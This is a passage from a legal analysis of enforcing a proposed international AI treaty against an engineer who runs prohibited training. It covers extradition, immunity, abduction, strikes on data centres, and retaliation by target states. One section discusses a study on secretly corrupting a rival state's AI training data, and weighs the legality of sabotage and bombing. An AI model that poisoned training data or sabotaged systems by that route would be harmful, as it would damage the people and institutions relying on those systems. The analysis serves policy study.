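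On 24 September 2021, Meng signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a case and later drop it if the defendant keeps to certain terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution* reports that she agreed that a four-page statement describing her false claims to the bank was accurate, and promised not to commit other crimes. In return, the United States withdrew its extradition request. The South China Morning Post's *No crime and no punishment as Meng Wanzhou admits wrongdoing without guilt* notes that the agreement did not require her to keep helping investigators. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

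She flew home that day, and China released Kovrig and Spavor at almost the same time. Michigan Public (2021) described the releases as an exchange. The American and Chinese governments both denied this, but the timing makes the denials hard to believe.

The United States still gained something from the arrest. At Huawei's own trial in Brooklyn in 2026, a prosecutor told jurors that a deal between the government and a top executive, presumably Meng, would seal the company's fate, according to Law360's *Feds' NY RICO Case Against Huawei Packs A Punch, Jury Told*. On 24 November, the jury found Huawei and three affiliates guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and sanctions violations (Frank 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Huawei plans to appeal.

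Canada suffered much of the retaliation, even though it had only acted on another country's request. A small member of an AI coalition would have good reason to let a wanted engineer leave rather than arrest her, unless the larger members had promised to support it if her government retaliated.

### Would a training run meet the double criminality test?

Suppose the engineer did a training run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations at home, about the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Country A punishes anyone who does an unauthorised run above 10²⁴, wherever it takes place, but Country C has no limit on training. A judge in Country C would find that the same run would have been legal there, so Country C would have to let her go.

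Holmes's reasoning would not justify extraditing the engineer. Canada already punished the kind of lie that Meng had allegedly told, but only Country A's limit would make the engineer's run criminal, and a court cannot treat the foreign law that defines the crime as part of its own law.

Country A might have a better chance of extraditing the engineer on a different charge. If she lied to a chip supplier about who would use its chips, and exposed the supplier to penalties under Country A's export controls, her case would closely resemble Meng's. Hacking and forgery are also crimes almost everywhere. But under the speciality rule, Country A could try her only for the crime for which she was extradited. An engineer who bought her chips openly and told no lies would not have committed fraud or hacking.

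The outcome depends on exactly what Country C's law prohibits.

| Country C's law on training | Does her run of 4 × 10²⁴ meet the test? |
|---|---|
| No limit | No |
| Licence needed above 10²⁵ | No, because her run would have been legal there |
| Limit of 10²⁴, with only a fine for breaking it | Usually not, since most extradition treaties require a possible prison sentence of at least a year |
| Prison for exceeding 10²⁴, but only in Country C | Depends on the extradition treaty, because Country A is punishing a run outside its own territory |
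| Prison for exceeding 10²⁴ anywhere in the world | Yes |

Pinochet's case shows why a law's territorial reach and starting date matter. In 1999 the House of Lords held that Britain could extradite him only for torture committed after late 1988, when torture abroad became a crime under British law. The ruling removed most of the charges, even though torture within Britain was already illegal before then.

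A common definition in the AI treaty would solve the problem between parties if it gave them all the same threshold, a long enough prison sentence and the same reach over runs abroad, all from the same date. Keeping the thresholds the same would be difficult, because the coalition would probably have to lower them as algorithms improved. If Country A lowered its limit in March and Country C in September, a run in June might be a crime only in Country A. National laws could avoid this by referring to whatever limit the treaty currently set, though some constitutions may not let an international body change the criminal law in this way.

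The parties could also agree not to apply the double criminality test at all. EU countries did this for 32 kinds of serious offence under the European Arrest Warrant. In August 2025, Italian police used one of these warrants to arrest a former Ukrainian officer who was on holiday there. Germany wanted him over the 2022 explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines, and classified the offence as sabotage, which is one of the exempt categories, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. Italy's highest court first blocked his surrender and later approved it. A Polish court refused to surrender another suspect in the same attack, partly because the judge regarded the attack as a lawful part of Ukraine's defence against Russia. So even close allies with a nearly automatic system can disagree about whether an act was a crime or a legitimate part of a country's defence.

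Country C does not consider her home state's law when it applies the test, so a definition shared by the treaty's parties is enough while she is there. If she gets home before anyone arrests her, that definition is useless, because her home state has no such offence and never accepted the treaty's definition.

### Two arrests in Milan

Extradition can depend heavily on the charge, as a case in Italy showed. On 16 December 2024, police in Milan arrested Mohammad Abedini, an Iranian engineer whom the United States accused of supplying drone technology to Iran. American prosecutors linked the technology to an attack in Jordan that killed three Americans. Three days later, Iran detained the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala (ABC News, *Italy's justice minister seeks to revoke the arrest of an Iranian*). Iran released her on 8 January, and on 12 January Italy's justice minister asked the court to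 free Abedini. He flew home the same day.

In its explanation, quoted by LaPresse (2025), the ministry said that no offence in Italy's criminal code corresponded to the first charge, conspiracy to violate the American law behind most US sanctions. The minister saw no evidence for the other charges, which concerned support for a terrorist organisation. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italian Minister Requests Revoking of Arrest of Detained Iranian Businessman*, the United States had not yet sent a formal extradition request, and Italian law required the court to follow the minister's wishes.

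The legal argument was reasonable. American prosecutors had charged Meng with fraud, whereas one of the charges against Abedini was for breaching sanctions that Italy did not share. But the minister acted only after Sala was home, and the two releases were probably connected. Abedini's case is more worrying for an AI coalition than Meng's, because an engineer accused of breaking a technology control is much closer to case 3 than a finance executive accused of lying to a bank.

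Seven months after Abedini's arrest, Italian police detained Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, as he got off a plane from China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant* announced the arrest in July 2025. American prosecutors had obtained a warrant in November 2023. They accused Xu of stealing research on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments from American universities and of taking part in Hafnium, a hacking campaign that exploited Microsoft's email servers. According to The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*, Xu had come to Milan on holiday with his wife and said the police had the wrong man.

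This time Italy carried out the extradition. A court approved it in April 2026 and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government then agreed, as Bloomberg's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026) reported. Xu left Italy on 25 April and appeared in court in Houston two days later on nine charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. China's foreign ministry criticised Italy's decision.

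Hacking, unlike breaking American sanctions, is a crime in Italy too. Other countries also regularly extradite foreigners for crimes that nearly every country punishes. In October 2026 the Netherlands extradited a Chinese man accused of helping to defraud Americans from scam centres in Cambodia (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam*, 2026). In November Italy surrendered a Kazakh national over the extortion of American hospitals and schools (U.S. Department of Justice, *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy*, 2026). Unauthorised AI training would need to be as widely recognised as a crime before third countries extradited people for it in the same way.

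### If the suspect works for a government

State employees may have immunity, which protects them from foreign courts even if the charge is valid. *Personal immunity* protects heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers from all foreign criminal courts while they are in office. Belgium's warrant for Congo's foreign minister failed for this reason. Diplomats have similar protection in the country that receives them. *Functional immunity* covers only official acts, but even junior officials can have it, and it lasts after they leave their jobs because the law treats those acts as the state's.

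An engineer at a state laboratory who trained a model on her government's orders would have a good claim to functional immunity, which protects people from foreign prosecution for acts they performed on behalf of their state. States disagree about which crimes are exceptions to this immunity. The International Law Commission's 2022 draft lists six, including genocide, war crimes and torture, but some governments reject that list. None of the six resembles AI training.

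A treaty can remove functional immunity, but perhaps only between its parties. In Pinochet's case, most of the judges held that a former head of state had no immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the torture convention. That convention defines torture as an act by officials or with their approval, so immunity for officials would make little sense. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly give up immunity for their own officials, but a non-party would not have given up immunity for its officials.

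Claiming functional immunity can be awkward for the home state, which normally has to say that the suspect was acting on its behalf. A government that had always denied running a superintelligence project would have to admit to one to protect the suspect. Using contractors can help a government hide its role. According to American prosecutors, officers of China's Ministry of State Security directed Xu, but he worked for Shanghai Powerock, one of many companies that did such hacking for the government. Claiming that he had acted for the Chinese state would have contradicted his defence that he was not the hacker.

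Functional immunity is also weaker for agents who work secretly in another country. In 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour and killed a photographer. Two of them pleaded guilty to manslaughter there, although France had admitted ordering the attack. An engineer whose government sent her to run a secret project inside a treaty party (case 1) would probably not be immune either. Her claim to immunity is much stronger in case 3, because she did the work in her own country.

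### Warrants that members did not carry out

The International Criminal Court's treaty removes immunity even for heads of state and obliges its parties to arrest anyone under a court warrant. Some parties have refused. When Vladimir Putin visited in September 2024, Mongolia, which depends on Russia for nearly all its fuel, did not arrest him and argued that he was immune. The court's judges ruled that Mongolia had broken its obligations and referred the matter to the other parties, which had few ways to punish it. Hungary welcomed Benjamin Netanyahu in April 2025 instead of arresting him, and announced that it would leave the court.

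Italy released a suspect of much lower rank. In January 2025, police in Turin arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, the head of a Libyan prison, whom the International Criminal Court (ICC) wanted for murder and torture. A court in Rome ordered his release two days later, and the government flew him home. Canestrini Lex, an Italian law firm, explains that the police had used the procedure for ordinary extraditions, although Italy has a separate law for the ICC. That law requires the justice minister to request the arrest, and the minister had not done so. The ICC's judges later found that Italy had failed to cooperate.

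An AI treaty could prevent the procedural problem by requiring each party to let its police and judges act without waiting for a minister. It would be much harder to make a party arrest someone from a country it depends on for fuel, trade or help with migration. The coalition could at least compensate members that lose trade because of an arrest. Enforcement would probably work better against engineers and company executives than against presidents, whose governments have more reason to start a crisis over an arrest.

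### What a warrant achieves when nobody is caught

Even an unexecuted warrant makes travel risky. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa because the country would have been obliged to arrest him. Travel limits could hurt AI researchers more, since many have studied abroad, attend foreign conferences or have family in other countries. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear of another arrest like Meng's. MIRI wants members to discourage their own researchers from visiting rogue states, so both sides might keep their experts at home. A home state can also impose exit bans to stop researchers from leaving.

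Protection at home does not always last. Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, seemed safe there from the International Criminal Court until his family fell out with his successor. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague.

There is less evidence that warrants deter people who are willing to stay at home. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and it has not caught any of them. The security company FireEye found fewer Chinese intrusions from the middle of that year, but it thought China's military reforms and the threat of American sanctions had also contributed. A warrant would probably most influence engineers who have not yet joined a prohibited project and can still choose a job that lets them travel.

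Prosecutors are more likely to catch a suspect if they keep the warrant secret, as in Xu's case, but a charge can't deter people who don't know about it. After an arrest, though, the suspect's colleagues may wonder whether there are secret warrants for them too. Xu's alleged partner, Zhang Yu, is still free. In October 2026 the United States offered $10 million for information about him, according to Zazoom's *Gli Usa mettono una taglia record sul socio dell’hacker estradato dall’Italia* (2026). A similar reward for information about an AI project might tempt people who work on it.

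Warrants can also discourage defection. The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, but an engineer will hesitate to accept it from a country that might put her in prison. To make the offer credible, the coalition would have to promise not to prosecute her for the work she reports, and every member would have to honour that promise, including any country where she changes planes. Members could also let engineers already charged surrender on terms like Meng's in return for full cooperation. If nobody accepts these offers, the project can continue, because an arrest warrant gives the coalition no power to shut down a data centre in the engineer's country.

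## May a coalition abduct, sabotage or strike when the home state refuses?

In case 4, the engineer works entirely in her own country, where the work is legal. Suppose her government has refused to close the project or hand her over, and sanctions have failed. A coalition could still abduct her, or sabotage or bomb the data centre. Governments have abducted fugitives, sabotaged weapons programmes and bombed nuclear sites. They usually broke international law by doing so, although their own courts were often willing to try the people they had seized.

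### Seizing a suspect abroad

In May 1960, Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, near his home in Buenos Aires and flew him to Israel. Argentina complained to the UN Security Council. The resulting resolution, quoted in Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela*, called the violation of a member's sovereignty incompatible with the UN Charter and asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation". The United States supported it. But the Council did not ask Israel to return Eichmann, and within weeks the two governments declared the dispute closed. Eichmann was convicted by an Israeli court and hanged in 1962.

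American courts will also try people whom the government has abducted. Under the *Ker-Frisbie* doctrine, named after Supreme Court decisions of 1886 and 1952, a court may try defendants however they were brought before it, provided the trial itself is fair. Ker, the defendant in the 1886 case, had been abducted from Peru.

The best-known modern example is *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992). American prosecutors accused Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor, of keeping a US drug agent alive so that others could continue torturing him. In 1990, men working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration seized the doctor in Guadalajara and flew him to Texas. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the extradition treaty with Mexico did not forbid abduction, so the trial could proceed. It accepted that the abduction might have violated general international law, but left that problem to the executive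 branch. The trial judge then acquitted Álvarez for lack of evidence. In 1994 the two countries signed a treaty banning such abductions, but it never took effect.

The United States went much further on 3 January 2026, when its special forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas while US forces struck targets in the city. According to Just Security, the operation took less than thirty minutes, and Venezuelan officials said at least 80 people died. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro’s Capture Was Not a Legal “Law Enforcement Operation”* (2026), the US ambassador told the Security Council that it was "a law enforcement operation" based on lawful indictments. The charges in New York included drug trafficking and weapons offences, and prosecutors later added conspiracy to commit torture.

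Maduro's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the case, arguing that he had immunity as a head of state (ABC News, *Maduro seeks to have charges dismissed under immunity claims*, 2026). Prosecutors reply that the United States has not recognised him as president since January 2019. A hearing is due on 17 December, and the trial should start in June 2027 if the motions fail (Torres, *New York Prosecutors Strengthen Case Against Nicolás Maduro*, 2026). Dodge (2026) writes in *U.S. Government Responds to Maduro’s Immunity Arguments* that the immunity claim "faces an uphill battle".

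### Why a trial does not make the seizure lawful

A criminal court can decide whether it may try the accused without settling whether the arrest wronged the country where it took place, because that country is not a party to the case. Dodge, in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Nicolás Maduro Immune from Prosecution in U.S. Courts?*, therefore sees no contradiction in saying that the United States broke international law by seizing Maduro and that an American court may still try him, a position lawyers summarise as "wrongly captured, properly detained".

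Under the *Lotus* rule, a state wrongs another if it enforces its law on the other's territory without consent. The US State Department's legal adviser told Congress in 1989 that arrests abroad without consent had no legal justification "aside from self-defense".

Some countries' courts refuse to try people brought to them through such arrests. In *Moti v The Queen* (2011), Australia's High Court stopped a prosecution because Australian officials had helped to deport the accused unlawfully from Solomon Islands. The Lowy Institute cites the case as evidence that a prosecution like Maduro's would probably fail in Australia. British courts have taken a similar view since 1993. An AI coalition that abducted the engineer would therefore need to try her in a member country whose courts would hear the case.

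A minority of lawyers think the Maduro raid was lawful. *Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?* (Kontorovich, 2026) argues that force does not violate a state's sovereignty if its legitimate government consents. The United States made a similar claim in 1989, when it invaded Panama and captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega, with the approval of the winner of the country's election. The UN General Assembly still condemned the invasion as a "flagrant violation of international law". Just Security's contributors reply that only the government in effective control of a country can give consent. Otherwise, a coalition could declare the engineer's government illegitimate and get permission for a raid from an opposition politician in exile.

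An engineer at a state laboratory would also have a better claim to immunity than Maduro. Dodge argues that drug trafficking is not an official act, and notes that it is illegal in Venezuela too. The engineer's work, by contrast, would be official and legal at home. Abducting her would leave the chips and her colleagues in place. If the coalition mainly wanted to question or prosecute her, it could try to lure her out of the country, as the FBI did with the hijacker Fawaz Yunis. That would at least avoid an arrest on foreign soil.

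### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or attacking another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The ban clearly covers bombing a data centre or launching a military raid to capture someone when the country where it happens objects. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, told DW that sending 150 aircraft into another state, bombing its air defences and kidnapping its president is a use of force, whatever the purpose.

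The UN Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on force. One is that the Security Council may authorise force against a threat to international peace, even if nobody has attacked anyone. This is the only clear legal basis for a strike on a dangerous AI project whose home state objects. But a permanent member could veto it, and Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty does not require the coalition to stop if the Council refuses.

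The other exception is self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state has to wait for the attack to begin. Those who think it can act earlier usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

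Most states and scholars now accept some right to stop an attack that is about to happen. A few would also allow preventive force against a danger that may develop later. According to Middle East Eye, Milanovic says most international lawyers consider that claim "legally untenable". Article XII makes this kind of claim. It cites Article 51 and says that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action to prevent the development of superintelligence, which would come before any attack.

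### What lawyers made of the strikes on Iran

The bombing of Iran's nuclear programme is the closest test of this claim. On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked nuclear sites, missiles and military commanders in Iran, and nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel said it faced destruction if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, but nobody claimed that Iran already had one.

Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of war, gave one of the more sympathetic assessments in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). He thinks the strikes fail the traditional test because no attack was about to begin. He prefers the "last window of opportunity" test he proposed in 2003, which allows a state to strike if an enemy has committed itself to attack, is able to do so, and will soon be impossible to stop.

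Even under this looser test, Schmitt thought the case could go either way. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and the UN's nuclear inspectors had found the day before the strikes that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Iran could also have moved a finished bomb into an underground bunker. But American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet two days after Israel struck.

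In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a professor of military law, compared the Israeli and US strikes on Iran to preventive war, because he saw no sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack and thought negotiation was still possible. He also found that states had not developed a new right to use force against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Few governments protested when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, but Israel kept that attack secret, and Gill does not treat silence as acceptance of a new rule.

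Milanovic called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal". Mary Ellen O'Connell, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, said that pre-emptive strikes are illegal unless the Security Council authorises them. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argued instead that Israel had lawfully responded to an imminent attack. Just Security notes that the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

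The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* notes that the attack came two days after American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva had agreed to continue talking. Milanovic told Middle East Eye that Iran had posed no imminent threat of attack even "on the broadest possible understanding of imminence". Powerful states' evident willingness to use preventive force does not by itself make it legal.

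### Could a training run count as an armed attack?

An AI coalition would have a harder case to make than Israel did. The table applies Schmitt's test to Iran in June 2025 and to an ordinary superintelligence project in a state outside the treaty.

| Requirement | Iran, June 2025 | A foreign superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to attack | Arguable, because its leaders had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction | Usually absent, because the developers want profit, scientific progress or security |
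| Capability to attack | Enriched uranium, but no known weapon | Unknown until the model exists, and perhaps for some time afterwards |
| Last chance to stop it | Arguable, because a bomb could be hidden but talks were continuing | Plausible near the end of a decisive training run, but hard to identify in advance |

The coalition's best argument is that waiting for a superintelligence to attack would make self-defence useless. A finished model can be copied to other sites quickly, and if MIRI is right, nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed. *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, quotes an older version of this argument, that no state has to wait for a first blow that might destroy its ability to resist.

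But the engineer and her government do not intend to attack anyone. The catastrophe MIRI fears would be an accident, and it would kill them too. International law does not treat an unsafe nuclear reactor as an armed attack on neighbouring countries, even though a meltdown could kill people there. The neighbours can demand safety measures and compensation, but they cannot bomb the reactor in self-defence.

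Just Security's analysis of the Maduro raid supports the same conclusion. It rejects the idea that drug trafficking is an armed attack, because deaths from drugs depend on many later events and are against the traffickers' own interests. The link between a training run and human extinction is at least as indirect, and extinction is even more clearly against the developers' interests.

Developing a dangerous technology is not an attack, even when the purpose is military. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the law for concentrating on the start and conduct of war while neglecting the peacetime development of technologies such as AI. This gap may be a good reason to negotiate an AI treaty, but it also means that a state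 outside the treaty has few existing legal duties it could violate.

The answer could be different if a government trained an AI system specifically to disable another country's defences and announced that it would use the system. That would meet Schmitt's commitment requirement, and he thinks states deserve more leeway when their survival is at stake. The MIRI draft's presumption about training runs above its compute limit covers far more than such cases. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would show that a developer had ignored the treaty, but it would be very weak evidence of an imminent attack.

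A strike must also obey the law of armed conflict, even if the decision to use force was lawful. Attackers may target only military objectives, and a data centre that trains a commercial model for hospitals is not obviously one. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses when the civilian staff of a data centre that serves an army might lose their protection from attack. They could lose it by taking a direct part in hostilities, but training a general-purpose model in peacetime would hardly qualify. The engineer would therefore almost certainly remain a civilian whom nobody may deliberately attack.

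### Sabotage that falls short of force

Sabotage is easier to justify legally if it causes no physical damage. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, examined how the United States might secretly corrupt the data that China uses to train AI systems. Their analysis, summarised in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, is one of the few legal studies of attacks on a foreign AI programme. They consider it "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development could amount to an imminent armed attack, so they rule out self-defence. But they think corrupting data would usually not be a use of force, so it would not need to be justified as self-defence.

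The main legal obstacle is then the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide freely. Corn and Jensen think carefully designed sabotage might avoid breaking this rule. That would be harder for an AI coalition, because its purpose would be to make a government give up a policy it is free to choose. Article XII would supply evidence of coercion, because it requires the attacker to make a public statement that amounts to a written demand. Some countries, including France, consider harmful cyber operations a violation of sovereignty even without coercion.

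More destructive sabotage is closer to a bombing. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reportedly came from the United States and Israel, and many lawyers think the attack was a use of force. Malware that switched off the cooling and burned out thousands of AI chips would do similar damage.

The coalition might call its sabotage a *countermeasure*, an otherwise illegal act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. The target must also have broken the law first, and a state that never joined the treaty does not break it by allowing a training run. The coalition could argue that the state had violated its general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries from its territory. That duty exists, but courts have mostly applied it to pollution and similar dangers that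 experts can measure. Countermeasures would be easier to justify against a former member that had kept its chips in breach of the exit terms.

Seizing chips before they arrive is legally simpler. A ship on the high seas is under the authority of the state whose flag it flies, and that state can let others search it. The United States already has agreements with Panama and Liberia, two of the largest shipping registries, for searching ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If such states joined the treaty, the coalition could lawfully stop many shipments to outsiders without entering their territory.

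### Does necessity excuse a strike?

International law sometimes excuses a state for breaking a rule when it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. No government protested, although the ship was registered in Liberia. Bombing hardware to prevent a disaster is roughly what Article XII proposes, but the *Torrey Canyon* was an abandoned wreck outside any country's territory, and its oil was already leaking.

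The danger must also be more than a possibility. In 1989 Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube because it feared environmental damage. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the dangers were too uncertain to justify abandoning it. The court added that a distant danger could still count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. MIRI's researchers might say the danger from superintelligence meets this test, but they could not point to the kind of scientific agreement the court would expect.

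A further rule probably defeats the defence altogether. Necessity cannot excuse the violation of a *peremptory norm*, a rule so basic that states may not agree to set it aside, and most lawyers count the ban on aggressive force as one. Gill thinks other states may still tolerate some illegal uses of force, citing the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999, but only when negotiation has virtually no chance and the force is limited to the emergency. A single strike on an empty data centre after months of refused offers might qualify, but a long bombing campaign against a country's technology industry would not.

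### The promise in paragraph 8

Paragraph 8 of Article XII is meant to solve the legal problem through a promise among the parties that a Protective Action meeting the article's conditions is "not construed as an act of aggression or justification for the use of force". Under the third-state rule, this promise cannot take away the rights of a non-party whose data centre the coalition has bombed.

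If the strike was an armed attack, the non-party's government could respond with necessary and proportionate force in self-defence and ask other states to help. Analysis in Just Security says Venezuela had these rights after the Maduro raid. A treaty member that was also the struck country's military ally would then have made two incompatible promises. Under the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties, so the ally could argue that paragraph 8 does not stop it from helping to resist an illegal attack.

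The clause makes more sense between members, because a state may consent to foreign force on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. A state that joins the AI treaty might similarly consent to strikes on its own secret projects. Lawyers disagree about whether such advance consent remains valid if the government objects at the time of the strike.

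Opponents could also use Article XII to challenge the entire AI treaty, including its harmless provisions on inspections and chips. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and the parties cannot save the rest by removing the offending part. A court would probably avoid this result by reading Article XII as permitting only force that the UN Charter already allows. The drafters could state that limit in one sentence, but Article XII would then add very little to members' existing right to use force against outsiders.

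### Last resort or preventive war?

Scher and colleagues defend the article mainly on safety grounds, and argue that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says. Other arms treaties leave the threat of force unstated, but Scher and colleagues state it openly in their draft because deterrence is central to the plan and a clear warning is less likely to lead to a miscalculation. Writing it down also let them add limits to curb abuse. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anything could justify limited military action, "or even war", saving humanity should.

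That is a serious moral argument. A government nearly certain that a project would kill everyone would have good reason to stop it, even illegally. The limits are also useful because they rule out annexation and regime change. The 2026 attacks on Venezuela and Iran show how easily a limited aim can grow.

The precedents cited are weaker. They are Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which followed Iraq's obstruction of UN weapons inspectors. The American and British governments claimed to be acting on earlier Security Council resolutions, but several other governments disputed this. These cases show that powerful countries sometimes use force against weapons programmes, not that the law permits it.

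The main objection to Article XII is that it would let states go to war over forecasts. The George W. Bush administration claimed a right to strike even when the probability of a future attack was "relatively low", according to Just Security, and most governments rejected that claim. MIRI's argument is similar, because a small chance of extinction seems to outweigh almost any ordinary harm. But the effects of a nuclear bomb are well known, whereas experts disagree about whether a given AI project would produce superintelligence and what would happen if it did. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than using spies to track its development. So better intelligence about the engineer's data centre would not settle whether it was dangerous enough to bomb.

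Other states could use the same reasoning against the coalition's founders. Many of the world's most capable models come from American companies. If developing superintelligence were enough to justify self-defence, any government that believed MIRI's warnings could claim a right to bomb data centres in Texas today, even without a treaty. The United States would reject that claim, and would struggle to explain why the same claim was valid against a weaker country.

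A better version of Article XII would require the coalition to seek the Security Council's authorisation before any strike, and to publish its evidence so that scientists outside the coalition could examine it. If a permanent member used its veto, the coalition could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, which cannot order military action but can show whether most governments support the strike. These steps would not make a vetoed strike lawful, and each would take time that the coalition might not have. They would still reduce the risk of bombing a harmless project, and governments that had seen the evidence would have less reason to help the target country fight back.

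## How do target states retaliate, and how could it escalate?

When foreign enforcement targets a state's citizens or companies, the state usually retaliates first with measures short of military force, such as court action, visa restrictions and export controls. In most recent disputes, neither side has gone beyond such measures.

### Laws against obeying foreign rules

A blocking law makes it illegal at home to obey another state's measure. The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996, when the United States was threatening foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. According to *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human-rights group Al-Haq, people and companies in the EU may not comply, even indirectly, with the foreign laws listed in the statute's annex. They can sue for losses those laws cause them and ask the European Commission for an exemption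 if defying the foreign law would seriously damage them.

The statute has been weak against a country that controls the dollar. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, and the EU added them to the statute's annex. The United States kept the sanctions in place, and European companies, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway, because losing the American market would have cost them far more than breaking the statute. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a company may normally end a contract with a sanctioned customer without explaining why, although it may have to prove that the sanctions were not the reason.

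China has more tools of this kind. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze the assets of people who help carry out foreign measures against China, and refuse them visas. In October 2025 China used the law against five American-linked subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, accusing them of assisting a US investigation into Chinese shipping. A month later, as part of the wider trade truce, the United States suspended the port fees resulting from the investigation, and China suspended its measures too. In November 2026 China extended its suspension for two months, according to Global Times' *China’s Commerce Ministry welcomes EU’s removal of Yusha Group* (2026).

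In April 2026 China added rules aimed at foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction in general. (White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* dates them 7 April, and Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* dates them 13 April.) Officials decide whether a foreign measure is improper partly by asking whether the foreign state has an adequate link to the conduct. International lawyers apply much the same test, and a coalition that punished the engineer for work she did at home would struggle to show such a link.

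Once Chinese officials have ruled against a measure, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. Foreigners who promote it can be put on a "Malicious Entity List" and face visa bans, frozen assets, fines and bans on trade. Reed Smith adds that Chinese companies can sue anyone who harms them by complying with the measure. A chip supplier that stopped repairing a laboratory's servers because of an AI treaty could therefore be sued in a Chinese court.

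China first used the rules in May 2026, against an EU subsidy investigation of Nuctech, which makes security scanners. On 19 August it used them against a similar investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports that China objected to European demands for information from banks in China. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) adds that China's order forbade any person or organisation to comply.

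The EU finished the investigation anyway and approved the purchase on 3 November, on conditions that last ten years and with an independent trustee checking compliance (The Brussels Times, *EU clears JD.com’s takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk*, 2026). JD.com had offered concessions in August because it wanted the shops. A blocking order would probably work the same way for AI. It could keep the coalition from getting bank records or electricity bills from the engineer's country, but it would not help a company that needed customers in member states.

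Companies that do business on both sides suffer most. In May 2026 China forbade its citizens and companies to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese petrochemical firms accused of dealing in Iranian oil. This was the first order under its older blocking rules, from 2021. The order could not unfreeze assets in the United States, and a Chinese bank that obeys it risks losing access to dollars.

### Sanctions, visa bans and exit bans

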